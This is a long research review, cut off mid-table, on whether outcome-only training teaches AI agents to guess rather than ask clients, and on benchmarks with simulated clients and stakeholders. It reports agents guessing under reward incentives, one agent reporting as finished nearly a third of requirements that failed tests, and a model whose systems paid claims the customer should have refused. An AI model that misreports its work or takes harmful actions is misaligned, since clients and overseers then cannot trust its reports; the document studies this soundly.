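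Suppose the model asks the client in two of eight rollouts and values the whole company in the other six. If she meant the whole company, the valuations score 1 and the questions score 0, which gives each valuation a result of +0.58 and each question a result of −1.73. If she meant the stake, all eight rollouts score 0 under all-or-nothing grading, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. It isn't penalised for guessing wrong, because asking scored just as badly.

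With partial credit, training reinforces the wrong guesses. The six valuations of the wrong thing earn 0.8 and the two questions earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap, so the results are again +0.58 and −1.73. The update therefore strengthens the wrong valuation as much as it would have strengthened a right one. If some of the rollouts had valued the stake, they would have scored higher and been reinforced more. But over many such tasks, the model could learn only which reading is more likely, because nothing in the request shows which one a particular client means.

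A model that asks questions in 1% of its attempts will ask none in about 92% of groups of eight attempts. If a model never asks, training gives it no information about asking, so its reluctance stays roughly the same, apart from any side effects of rewarding other behaviour. Some of the standard prompts for one-shot tasks tell the agent not to ask questions. If the agent obeys, there are no questions to penalise, and it may learn only to proceed without asking when given such a prompt. Whether this habit carries over to prompts that allow questions has to be tested, because it can't be worked out from the reward.

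### An experiment in which the user could answer

Sun and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on asking questions, although it did not use one-shot tasks. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, to find the functions in a program that need changing and to answer difficult research questions by searching. A language model made the requests vague, and GPT-5-Nano played a user who had the original requests and could answer questions about them.

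Their full method rewards task success, easy questions and respect for the user's preferences about the conversation. For comparison, they also trained a version rewarded only for task success. This is the closest published test of whether rewarding only the result makes a model worse at asking questions.

On the programming task, training only for success raised the model's task score from 38.59 to 56.77. Its "proactivity" score, which measures how well an agent handles questions, fell from 43.70 to 42.45 on that task and rose from 37.60 to 39.60 on the research task. Its score for respecting users' preferences fell much further, from 69.07 to 57.43 on programming and from 64.76 to 48.21 on research. Sun and colleagues conclude that training purely for the task harms interaction. Their final scores support this for preferences, but the scores for handling questions barely changed.

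An agent passes on proactivity if the user could easily use the original request to answer every question it asked. It fails if it asked for something the user didn't know or would have to look up, or if it got a vague task wrong without asking anything. Two agents could therefore have the same proactivity score even if one asked far more questions.

Another comparison did track the number of questions. When Sun and colleagues removed only the reward for good questions, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or would have had to work to answer. They describe the agent as lazy and too reliant on the user. This behavior is expected when a user is there to reply, because an answer might help with the task and a pointless question doesn't lower the agent's reward. A reward for results alone therefore doesn't necessarily make models stop asking. If one-shot training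 does discourage questions, the more likely cause is that nobody answers them.

Sun and colleagues also trained two agents that had no user to ask, one on precise requests and one on vague ones. The second is almost exactly the model needed to study whether such training teaches guessing. They report how well it did the task, but not whether it would ask questions if it had a user.

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) also trained a model to handle ambiguous requests, such as restaurant bookings, by talking to a simulated user. They compared their method with prompting, imitation of example dialogues, and training on pairs of good and bad dialogues. None of these methods rewards the model for task success alone, and their own reward covers the format and quality of the questions but not task success. The experiment therefore can't show how an ordinary task reward affects whether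 a model asks questions.

### Training on problems that always have an answer

The best controlled evidence comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems and measured their behaviour before and after. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. During ordinary training, a correct answer received a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both received 0.

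These are small one-shot tasks, and a guess with even a slight chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. After training, all four models were much less likely to say that they didn't know. On word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, admitted not knowing 30% of the time before training and 8% afterward.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. In one, the model has to say how many words would fit in a student's 30- to 45-minute speech without being told how fast she speaks. The table compares the two kinds of training.

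| Model | "I don't know" to unanswerable problems, ordinary training | The same, with 10% unanswerable problems | Correct on MATH-500, ordinary training | The same, with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |

MATH-500 is a standard set of solvable problems. Accuracy sometimes fell more on other sets, including by 10 percentage points for one model on a set of only 40 problems. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it learned to refuse reliably.

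This is strong evidence that the choice of training tasks can cause a model to answer when it shouldn't. Changing a tenth of the problems reversed the behaviour in three of the four models, while the models, algorithm and instruction stayed the same. This is a concern for converted tasks, because reviewers who check that a task's files are sufficient remove the equivalent of that 10%.

The models' new caution carried over to factual questions with no known answer, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from saying "I don't know" 9% of the time to 99%. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so the model may have become too ready to refuse anything that wasn't maths, rather than learning to recognise unanswerable questions in general.

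These figures should not be applied directly to professional agents, for two reasons. First, saying "I don't know" ends the conversation, while asking a clarifying question continues it, and a model might lose one habit and keep the other. Second, a maths problem with a missing number can't be solved, but an analyst given a vague request can usually produce something useful. A model that completes a valuation and states its assumptions has not failed in the same way as one that invents a student's speaking speed to solve a maths problem.

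### Paying less attention to the request

Models may also become less likely to notice that a request is incomplete. Liu and colleagues found that agents often kept working when the task description read "xxxx", and they looked for a cause in training. They trained seven models to imitate recorded attempts at household chores, simple experiments and online shopping, always with a complete task description. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. Over 800 training updates, attention to the task description generally fell and attention to the current situation rose.

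A model can give the task low attention weights and still use it, since information about the task can reach the model by other routes. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, if the recording showed an agent choosing a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one. As training went on, the models in most settings became more likely to choose the recorded action, even though it no longer fit the task.

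They say this happens because the next step is often predictable from the situation. If a shopper has selected a colour and a size, the next step is usually to buy, and a model can learn this without checking what the customer wanted. A model could easily learn the same shortcut in office work. After enough complete valuation tasks, it might learn that a folder with three years of accounts calls for a valuation of the whole company.

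Most of this training was imitation, but a model with 4 billion parameters showed the same changes after reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that training on complete tasks can weaken a model's response to the request, which would make gaps easier to miss. It doesn't show how much less often the model would then ask a question.

Liu and colleagues also reduced the effect by adding a penalty during training if the model became less sensitive to a change of task. Training on complete requests therefore does not inevitably cause the problem, though the remedy needs a second version of each task for comparison.

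### What happens to uncertainty in reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides less direct evidence. It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, some because information is missing. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog without saying what it weighs. A model passes if it avoids a definite answer, whether by asking about the weight, expressing uncertainty or saying that it doesn't know, so the results don't show how often models ask clarifying questions.

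One part of the study followed Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The model learns to imitate good responses in the first stage and learns from preferences between responses in the second. The third stage is reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them. The first two stages improved abstention on most kinds of question, and the third made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers affects how models handle questions that have no such answer.

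However, when a question lacked background information, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples for imitation contained too few such cases. If so, training on complete requests does harm during imitation as well as reinforcement learning, which fits what Liu and colleagues found.

The study's best-known result is that training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24%. This figure comes from comparing two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the models they were made from. Both learned to reason mainly by imitating other models' written reasoning, so the figure does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. The drop may reflect a habit they copied from models trained with reinforcement learning.

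The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning, then gave a definite answer anyway. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on solvable problems but did not make it abstain more, and sometimes made it abstain less. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. In these cases, the models don't act on their doubt, and a reward for final answers would discourage them from acting on it.

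### Marks for guessing and ratings of single replies

Kalai and colleagues (2025) make this argument more generally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a test gives one mark for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model should always guess. They propose deducting marks for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty in advance. In the valuation example, a penalty of three marks would reduce the average reward for guessing to 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model would do better to admit uncertainty. But this argument is about incentives and doesn't show how models actually change. The proposed penalty would also leave the client with no valuation. A one-shot grader can discourage guessing, but it can't reward the model for asking the client for the information it needs.

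The older method, training on preferences between single replies, could have a similar effect. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that it leads models to assume one interpretation of an ambiguous request, because raters never see how the conversation would continue after a clarifying question. They instead simulate the next turns for users who mean different things, and judge the question by the answers those users finally receive. Models trained this way were better at giving each user the intended answer. However, the preference stage of Tülu 3 generally improved abstention, so rating single replies doesn't always make models overconfident.

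### Other reasons a model might not ask

Prompts affect how often models ask questions or abstain, but they don't fully explain why models guess. In *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked more than twice as many questions when told that the user was waiting to answer as when told that the user was busy. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention with a prompt that described when a model should not give a definite answer. But the agents that received "xxxx" as their task mostly responded with actions, even though they had explicit permission to ask. The prompt also can't explain the change in the maths experiment, because the instruction to say "I don't know" was the same before and after training.

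Developers may also have trained their models to avoid asking questions, believing that users dislike interruptions. If users do dislike them, they should complain when an agent asks more. Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three agents. The agent they had trained to ask questions did so in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79% of cases. They often criticised GPT-5 and the untrained model for asking too few. Some also complained about generic or excessive questions from the agent that asked most. The participants were paid and had time to reply, and a managing partner between meetings might be less patient. Even so, the study suggests that people object mainly to bad questions rather than to being asked at all.

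The text models first learn from could also be responsible. Books, reports and code mostly record finished work, so a model that imitates them presumably sees many more memos than emails asking what the memo should cover. This predicts that models will be reluctant to ask even before reinforcement learning begins. The small models in the maths experiment were already fairly unwilling to say "I don't know" before this training made them more so, with average rates of no more than about 20% at the start.

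*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and language models in dialogues where one person gives another instructions such as "that but on the other side". The people rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to and tended to act on an assumption, while the language models sometimes asked. A model that only copied people would have no reason to ask more often than they did, so imitation can't fully explain the models' behaviour.

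Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaRT* that a model copying successful conversations may learn to stop asking questions when the conversation gets long or the last reply sounds confident, rather than when it has the information it needs. If so, it will stop at the wrong time when those cues are misleading, whether or not its final training used one-shot tasks.

Finally, the model may not notice that anything is missing. It would then also do badly when asked directly whether a request was ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer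 the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases.

The 60–80% figure overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would have scored 100% on the ambiguous ones. The prompt asked for an answer, which may partly explain the 5%, and the models are now old. But the gap between the two figures is large enough to show that failing to notice ambiguity was not the only obstacle. Su and Cardie blame rewards that favour answers over expressions of uncertainty, although their experiment didn't vary the rewards.

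Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask. The passages helped them answer more questions correctly but could not show which Annie the user meant. An agent given a full folder may also be less likely to ask, even when the folder doesn't show what the client meant.

Failing to notice the gap is a better explanation when the request lacks a fact, such as the lost contract, and its wording doesn't hint that anything is missing. Training may still be partly responsible for that failure if complete tasks teach models to pay less attention to the request.

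Only the training explanation predicts that a model given the same prompt will ask fewer questions the more it trains on tasks where nobody replies. The maths experiment found a similar decline in how often small models said "I don't know". No one has yet tested whether this training makes models ask fewer clarifying questions in professional work.

Some evidence also counts against a large, general effect. When Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6 on one-shot customer support tasks, its scores on a separate benchmark of customer service conversations went up, so the training evidently didn't ruin its ability to talk to people. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked most often in *PersonaCUABench*, though both have presumably had a lot of reinforcement learning. But their developers may have trained them separately to ask, or given them enough interactive tasks to offset the one-shot ones.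 OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the mixture of tasks they used, so comparing finished models can't distinguish between these possibilities.

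## How are clients and stakeholders simulated, and how do agents do with them?

A simulated client is a language model or a script that holds facts the agent lacks and reveals them when asked. Agents do much better with such a client than without one. On a set of freelance software jobs, access to the client raised one small model's success rate from 6% to 49%. But agents seldom find out everything the client could tell them, and they often fail to act on what they learn. The best agent fully completed only eight of 101 larger jobs in a simulated company.

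The simulated users in *LHAW* do little more than supply one or two missing details. In more recent benchmarks, the simulated clients and colleagues know most of a project's requirements, and some are busy, mistaken or away.

### The parts of a simulated client

Two older benchmarks established the basic design. In τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024, a simulated user talks to an agent that can use tools. Li and colleagues explain that the benchmark scores the agent on the final state of the environment. If a customer wants to change a booking, for example, a program can check whether the right booking changed, regardless of how the conversation went.

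TheAgentCompany puts the agent in a small software firm and gives it 175 tasks in areas such as project management, finance and human resources. Language models play the colleagues, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The agent can earn points for intermediate steps, such as consulting a colleague about a reimbursement.

AgentClinic applies the idea to medicine by turning exam cases into patient interviews, so the agent has to ask about symptoms that the exam question would have listed.

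To simulate the client in the valuation job, a task writer would start with what the client privately knows, including the partner's departure, the lost contract and her preference for a range. The writer then needs a rule for when the client discloses these facts. If she volunteers them all in her first reply, the task is hardly different from one with a complete request. If she mentions the lost contract only when the agent asks about that contract by name, a reasonable agent will never learn of it.

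In SWE-Clar, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built from Upwork jobs, the simulated client answers a focused question fully and corrects any false assumption in it. If the agent asks for the whole specification at once, the client asks which part of the work it wants to discuss first. Under this rule, an analyst would learn about the contract by asking whether the forecast was still accurate, but not by writing "please send me everything relevant".

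The writer can also decide how the client behaves. *SWE-DIVE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives its simulated users different personas. Some stakeholders in *FDE-Gym* have limited patience, want to see evidence before they answer, or are unavailable for part of the project. An agent must then choose its questions more carefully, and sometimes wait or find somebody else who knows.

Language models make mistakes when they play clients, so some benchmarks check their replies. In SWE-Clar, a supervisor agent compares each draft reply with the full requirements and returns it if it is wrong, leaves out something the coding agent asked for, or reveals too much. The coding agent sees only the approved version. The supervisor sent back replies to 561 of 4,418 questions. Revision changed 46.0% of these from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong. Most of the rest had already been right.

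This is good evidence that the review helped, but the comparison covers only the replies the supervisor returned, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the supervisor missed. GPT-5.6 Luna played both the client and the supervisor in the standard set-up, and a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

The last part is a grader, and SWE-Clar has two. First, the finished software must pass every acceptance test. Second, a copy of the agent that has seen the same conversation answers roughly five questions about what the client wants, and a judge model scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. The copy that writes the software never sees these questions, because they might point it to something it had failed to ask about. The two scores help distinguish an agent that misunderstood the client from one that understood but wrote faulty code.

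### Role-play and scripts

A language model that plays a client without a script can answer almost any question in ordinary language. But it may give two agents different answers to the same question, or make something up, as the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* often did. *FDE-Gym* uses scripted stakeholders instead, because switching the model that plays the user can change an agent's success rate by several percentage points.

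The researchers scripted more than 130 people, fixing in advance what each one knows, what they wrongly believe and under what conditions they will disclose something. A small language model only identifies the topic of each question.

Suppose the engineering company's bookkeeper wrongly believes that the lost contract will be renewed. If her answers are scripted, every agent that asks her about the forecast gets the same wrong answer and has the same chance to discover the mistake by asking someone else. A model playing the bookkeeper might concede the mistake as soon as an agent questioned it, which would make the task easier for that agent than for the others.

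A script can contain only what its writer foresaw. An analyst might ask an unusual question that makes the client reconsider the buy-out, and a program that sorts questions by topic cannot reproduce that.

*SWE-Together* (2026) combines the two approaches. It starts from recorded sessions in which a real user worked with a coding agent. A simulator then tells a new agent what that user wanted, but only when the new agent's actions meet conditions drawn from the recording.

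Unlike real clients, SWE-Clar's simulated clients also know the final version of every requirement from the start, including those that emerged late in the original conversation. This matters for the results because an agent that asks good questions at the outset can learn in minutes what the freelancer may have had to wait weeks to hear.

### How much of the loss questions recover

SWE-Clar contains 100 tasks. The agent first inspects the files and questions the client, with no time limit, then builds the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, the most of nine models. Claude Opus 5 passed 63%, but on 100 tasks that gap is too small to establish that GPT-6 Astra is better. GLM-5.3 Flash came last with 39%.

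These scores are strict because an agent fails a task if it misses any one of the task's roughly five requirements. GPT-6 Astra's software met 88.5% of the individual requirements.

Li and colleagues ran two of the smaller models under three conditions to measure how much the client contributed. In the table, the understanding score is the average mark on the questions about what the client wanted.

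| Model and measure | Nobody to ask | Could question the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, understanding | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, understanding | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

Talking to the client recovered 62% of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna lost for lack of information and 52% of those that GLM-5.3 Flash lost. The remaining gap is large, and both models also failed a large share of tasks with complete requirements. Li and colleagues did not run the stronger models under all three conditions, so we don't know how many of GPT-6 Astra's 33 failures better questions would have prevented.

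Asking the simulated client may help more than asking a real one would. The tests call each program through a fixed interface, with particular commands, field names and error codes. An agent that can't ask could write a sensible program and still fail because it named a field differently. The simulated client knows these details and supplies them on request, whereas many real clients would leave them to the freelancer.

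Agents stopped asking early, even though nothing limited the number of questions. Excluding unusually short and long conversations, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34–54% of the initially hidden requirements by the end, depending on the model. These percentages understate what agents learned, because a requirement counts only if the client has stated every part of it. Agents could often work out the rest from a partial answer or from the files, so they met far more requirements than the client had fully explained.

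Li and colleagues also tested letting the two smaller models keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Success fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The models also did worse on the questions about what the client wanted. The researchers suggest that the models confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. Since this client's requirements never change, a late question could reveal nothing that an early one couldn't. The result is a reason to settle as much as possible before building, but it isn't evidence against consulting clients who learn from drafts.

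### When the client asks for the wrong thing

The client's request in SWE-Clar is incomplete, but it describes software the client needs. *FDE-Gym* also includes requests to solve the wrong problem. Its 95 tasks are spread across 20 settings that industry experts adapted from real projects. The agent acts as a forward-deployed engineer, someone a vendor sends to work inside a customer's organisation.

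In one setting, a vice-president at a well-drilling company wants a success story about generative AI for the November board meeting, and asks for a daily summary email and a chat box called "Ask your wells". The vice-president adds that a system for classifying downtime is already in place, so it is outside the project.

An agent could deliver the email and the chat box on time and still save the company no money. The company claims a monthly credit from its contractor for downtime the contractor caused. The existing system sorts downtime by keyword and wrongly attributes some of it to the contractor. Each month, at least one line of the claim ends in dispute, which suspends that month's credit.

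To help the company, the agent has to change the system that the vice-president excluded. It needs to find the relevant rule in the contract, confirm its reading with the cost engineer and get approval from someone who is unavailable that week. The job therefore involves a missing fact, a wrongly stated problem and a missing permission. The simpler clarification benchmarks leave out information but state the right problem.

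The grader runs the delivered system on new data and measures something the customer cares about, such as the hours of downtime correctly charged to the contractor. It calculates the business uplift as

U = (delivered − unchanged) / (reference − unchanged)

where the terms are the results from the agent's system, the customer's unchanged system and a solution written by experts. The score is then

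S = U − C

where C is the total charge for contacting people. If the agent causes an incident, for instance by taking an unauthorised action, the grader sets any positive uplift to zero before subtracting C.

Suppose the unchanged system correctly charges 100 hours to the contractor, the experts' system 200 and the agent's 170. The agent's system adds 70 hours and the experts' adds 100, so the uplift is 70/100, or 0.7. Subtracting a penalty of 0.14 for the agent's contacts gives a score of 0.56. These three figures match the averages for Claude Opus 5.5, which did best of 13 model configurations when the agents got the customers' own requests.

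An agent that builds exactly what the customer asks for, without investigating further, scores at most 0.2 unless the request is already correct and complete. Tasks with such requests prevent an agent from doing well simply by distrusting every customer.

### Unstated rules and misdirected requests

The researchers tested agents with four versions of the instructions and kept everything else the same. The table gives the three leading models' scores on the 20 original tasks with each version.

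| What the instructions contained | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem, all rules and constraints, and the scoring | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| A clear statement of the problem | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| A vague request for roughly the right thing | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| The customer's own request, which may aim at the wrong problem | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

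The average drop was 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.39) when the agents had to discover the constraints. The further drop for a vague and then possibly misdirected request was 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.14), so it could be zero or fairly substantial. *FDE-Gym* reports that its researchers had expected a wrongly stated problem to be the main difficulty. They suggest that an agent that has to search for the constraints anyway also finds out what the customer needs.

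This explanation is plausible for the drilling job, where anyone who reads the contract and talks to the cost engineer will hear about the disputed claims. But the 0.04 is an average that includes tasks where the customer's request was not misdirected. In three of the 20 tasks, the last two versions of the instructions were identical. The loss could therefore be larger where the customer misunderstood the problem.

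Misdirected requests can also lower agents' performance in another benchmark, XYEval, where users ask for help with a solution they have already tried and don't describe the problem behind it. *FDE-Gym* cites relative drops of up to 46.7%. The drilling agent has documents, data and other people that can contradict the vice-president, while an agent that talks to a single mistaken user may have no other source of information. A misdirected request does less damage if the agent can speak to the people who deal with the problem every day.

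Weaker models' scores fell more as the instructions became vaguer. GPT-5.5 scored 0.51 with the rules and constraints, 0.15 with only a clear statement of the problem, and 0.06 with the customer's own request. Some models made things worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below zero on 79 of the 95 tasks that used the customer's own request, mostly because its systems did harm, for example by paying claims that the customer should have refused.

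### How charges for questions affect the scores

*FDE-Gym* sets a price per message for each stakeholder. The price rises when the agent exhausts that person's patience or ignores a restriction on contacting them. Waiting a day or using a trial version of the system can also cost something, but a message that gets no answer is free. Nobody tells the agent that contact has a cost, though the staff directory and documents contain clues about whom to approach.

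When the instructions left out the constraints, the three leading models asked 11–13 questions per task instead of 4–7, and the average charge rose by between 0.11 and 0.14. That increase accounts for roughly 40–50% of the drop of 0.28, and the rest came from delivering worse systems. An agent that asked exactly the right questions would still score lower than one that had the constraints from the start.

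The deductions also reduce the number of resolved tasks. A task counts as resolved only if it scores at least 0.8 and has no incident. GPT-6 Astra's systems reached an uplift of 0.8 on 36 of the 95 tasks, but only nine counted as resolved after the deductions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the number fell from 40 to 14.

The experts who wrote the tasks set the prices, and the researchers acknowledge that these are stand-ins for the cost of people's time rather than measurements of it. Both models would have resolved more tasks at lower prices. The uplift figures are therefore a better guide to the quality of the delivered system, since the final scores also depend on a judgement about how much a customer minds being asked questions.

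### Finding out who knows

The client in the valuation example could answer for the whole company, but on many projects the agent first has to work out whom to ask. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) simulates an engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, each with distinct responsibilities and limited knowledge. It has 101 assignments, each in a different real software project, and uses private tests to check the results.

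Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German trade-press article, reports that the agent starts with a handover note averaging a little over 200 words and that the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent also has a project board, chat histories and documents in several versions, some of which conflict. It has eight hours to find out what to build, write it and hand it over. A typical reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files.

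When Claude Opus 5.5 first asked about an item on the project board, it went to the colleague responsible for that item in 93% of cases. Yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it sometimes never followed up after a colleague asked it to wait. Cornelißen reports that this happened in 153 of 450 such deferrals.

The agent had noticed the gap and asked the right person, but then lost track of the question. This differs from failing to notice a gap, and it cannot happen in a benchmark where the client answers every question immediately. A reminder list might solve much of the problem, although the study didn't test one.

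The agents still differ in whether they contact anyone. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged less than one message per assignment and obtained just under 2% of the requirements that colleagues knew. In *FDE-Gym*, Mistral Small 4 asked 0.7 questions per task and learned 6% of the key facts, while the three leading models asked 10–12 questions and learned 72–85%.

SWE-Clar can't show this difference because its instructions tell the agent to clarify missing details before it starts to build, so it tests how well an agent questions a client when told to. The leading models' questions in *FDE-Gym* are better evidence that they will consult people who are available, but the staff directory and messaging command make asking an obvious step. An agent has much less encouragement to ask when a user sends a vague email and waits for a finished report.

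### When an agent has the facts and still fails

An agent that learns everything the client knows may still deliver poor work. In *FDE-Gym*, Claude Opus 5.5 obtained every key fact held by the stakeholders on 23 tasks, but its system reached an uplift of 0.8 on only ten of them. The three leading models obtained every key fact in 73 cases in total. Their average uplift in those cases was 0.66, about the same as their averages over all tasks (0.60 to 0.70).

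Across all 13 configurations, those that learned more of the facts also delivered better systems, so we can't conclude that the facts made no difference. The leading models may have obtained every fact mostly on tasks that were hard for other reasons. But something besides missing facts clearly also holds the models back, since none scored more than 0.82 on the original tasks even with all the rules in the instructions.

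With those fuller instructions, the leading models' uplift was 0.81–0.90, compared with an average of 0.66 when they had collected every key fact by asking. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different sets of tasks and the fuller instructions also explained the scoring. Still, they suggest that agents may use facts better when they get them all in one place than when they have to assemble them from a dozen replies.

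SWE-CoWork provides a more direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests that a correct solution should newly pass and completed eight of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed seven. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start, each model's test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, but Xuan reports that neither completed more assignments.

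The unchanged number of completed assignments is weaker evidence than it looks, because an assignment counts only if every test passes, and on jobs this large an agent can improve a great deal and still fail a test. The 16-point difference shows that the missing information mattered. But even with complete requirements, GPT-6 Astra failed about a fifth of the tests, and better questions could not have prevented those failures.

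Cornelißen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 knew the relevant requirement in 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement. GPT-6 Astra classified the agent's behaviour for this analysis, and the researchers call the links between behaviour and results exploratory, so the exact share may be off. The agent also reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them, nearly a third, failed their tests. A client relying on those reports would have taken faulty or incomplete work to be finished.

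An example from SWE-Clar shows how an agent can understand a requirement but write code that violates it. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should return an empty result. But its program first converted any input into a list. This turned one kind of invalid input into a valid empty list, so the program returned an empty result instead of an error. For each model Li and colleagues tested, 6% to 8% of all requirements had a correct explanation but failing code.

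A human professional would also forget things and make mistakes, but none of these three benchmarks yet measures how often. Li and colleagues report no test results for the freelancers who did the original jobs. *FDE-Gym* uses expert solutions to show that its tasks can be solved, but the experts who wrote them knew all the facts. Its researchers are now collecting results from industry experts who start with only the customer's request and must question the same scripted stakeholders as the agents.

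## What happens when feedback and new information arrive after the first draft?

AI agents often act on a comment about their draft but miss its consequences elsewhere in the work. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long professional projects in which clients respond along the way, and the best system's final work scored 65.0 out of 100. Comments do seem to help. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that one round of expert comments raised the share of freelance jobs that agents completed by 11–14 percentage points, although some of that gain may have come from having a second try.

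Revising takes different skills from asking good questions at the start. The agent has to work out what a comment means, find everything it affects, and change it without damaging the rest. When the client in the valuation example mentions the lost contract, the analyst has to remove it from the forecast, recalculate the value and correct every sentence that uses the old figure, but leave the company's debts unchanged. Some comments require no change at all. *FilingLoop* (2026), a benchmark on corporate filings, lets the agent answer each comment by revising the text, explaining it, asking for information or declining. GDPval tests none of this because the agent submits its work only once, and in SWE-Clar the agent can't contact the client after the coding starts.

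### Changing everything affected and nothing else

Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, give the example of a workbook that puts California's electricity total for January at 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, when the source records imply 20,075,477. The agent has to correct the workbook, the chart in the meeting slides and any conclusions based on the figure, while leaving the raw records and the figures for other states and months as they are. They call it under-editing when the agent misses a necessary change, and over-editing when it changes something it should have left alone.

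They tested three products, WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, on 170 tasks of this kind, and a program checked the files. On the 50 easiest tasks, Codex made the requested change every time but passed only 42, because in the other eight it also made a hidden worksheet visible. On the 70 medium tasks, the three products passed 50–63%. On the 50 hardest, which each involve a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document, no product passed any.

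Some of the work may have been useful despite the zero. An agent fails a task if it misses a single check, some checks may reject acceptable alternatives, and no independent experts reviewed the files. But several of the mistakes would matter to a client. In one case, the agent reportedly replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number, so the figure was right but would not update when the data changed. In another, the agent correctly moved a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but deleted the condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice. A client who checked only the change she had asked for would miss both mistakes.

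Such damage can accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that three leading models of the time corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) describes a research system that rewrites its whole report after every round of comments, so a comment on one paragraph can lead to damage in any of the others.

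### Projects in which the client keeps responding

Liu and colleagues worked with 13 experts and used real materials to rebuild 11 projects, including a refinancing, an audit, a home interior design and a drug safety report. The projects contain 150 subtasks. Of the 661 input files, 423 arrive after the project has started, and each project has two to 15 later releases of material or feedback.

The agent works in the same folders throughout and builds on its own earlier files. Nobody replaces a faulty file with a correct one, so a mistake in the second subtask can still affect the tenth, though the agent can go back and fix it.

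The simulated clients and reviewers respond at scheduled points, and what they say depends on the agent's work. In the refinancing project, for example, the agent writes a presentation for lenders in the fifth subtask, revises the financing terms in the seventh and prepares an invitation to lenders in the tenth. The simulated lenders read these three documents and send questions about them, which the agent has to answer in the eleventh. Agents that write different documents can therefore get different questions.

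However, the agent can't choose to show the lenders a rough version of the terms after the sixth subtask. DeliverBench therefore tests how well agents respond to feedback, but not whether they seek it at the right time. The schedule makes the systems easier to compare, since they all hear from the client at the same stages, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the schedule doesn't fully capture open-ended communication with clients.

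The table compares each system's average score on the subtasks with its score for the final package.

| System | Subtasks | Final package | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
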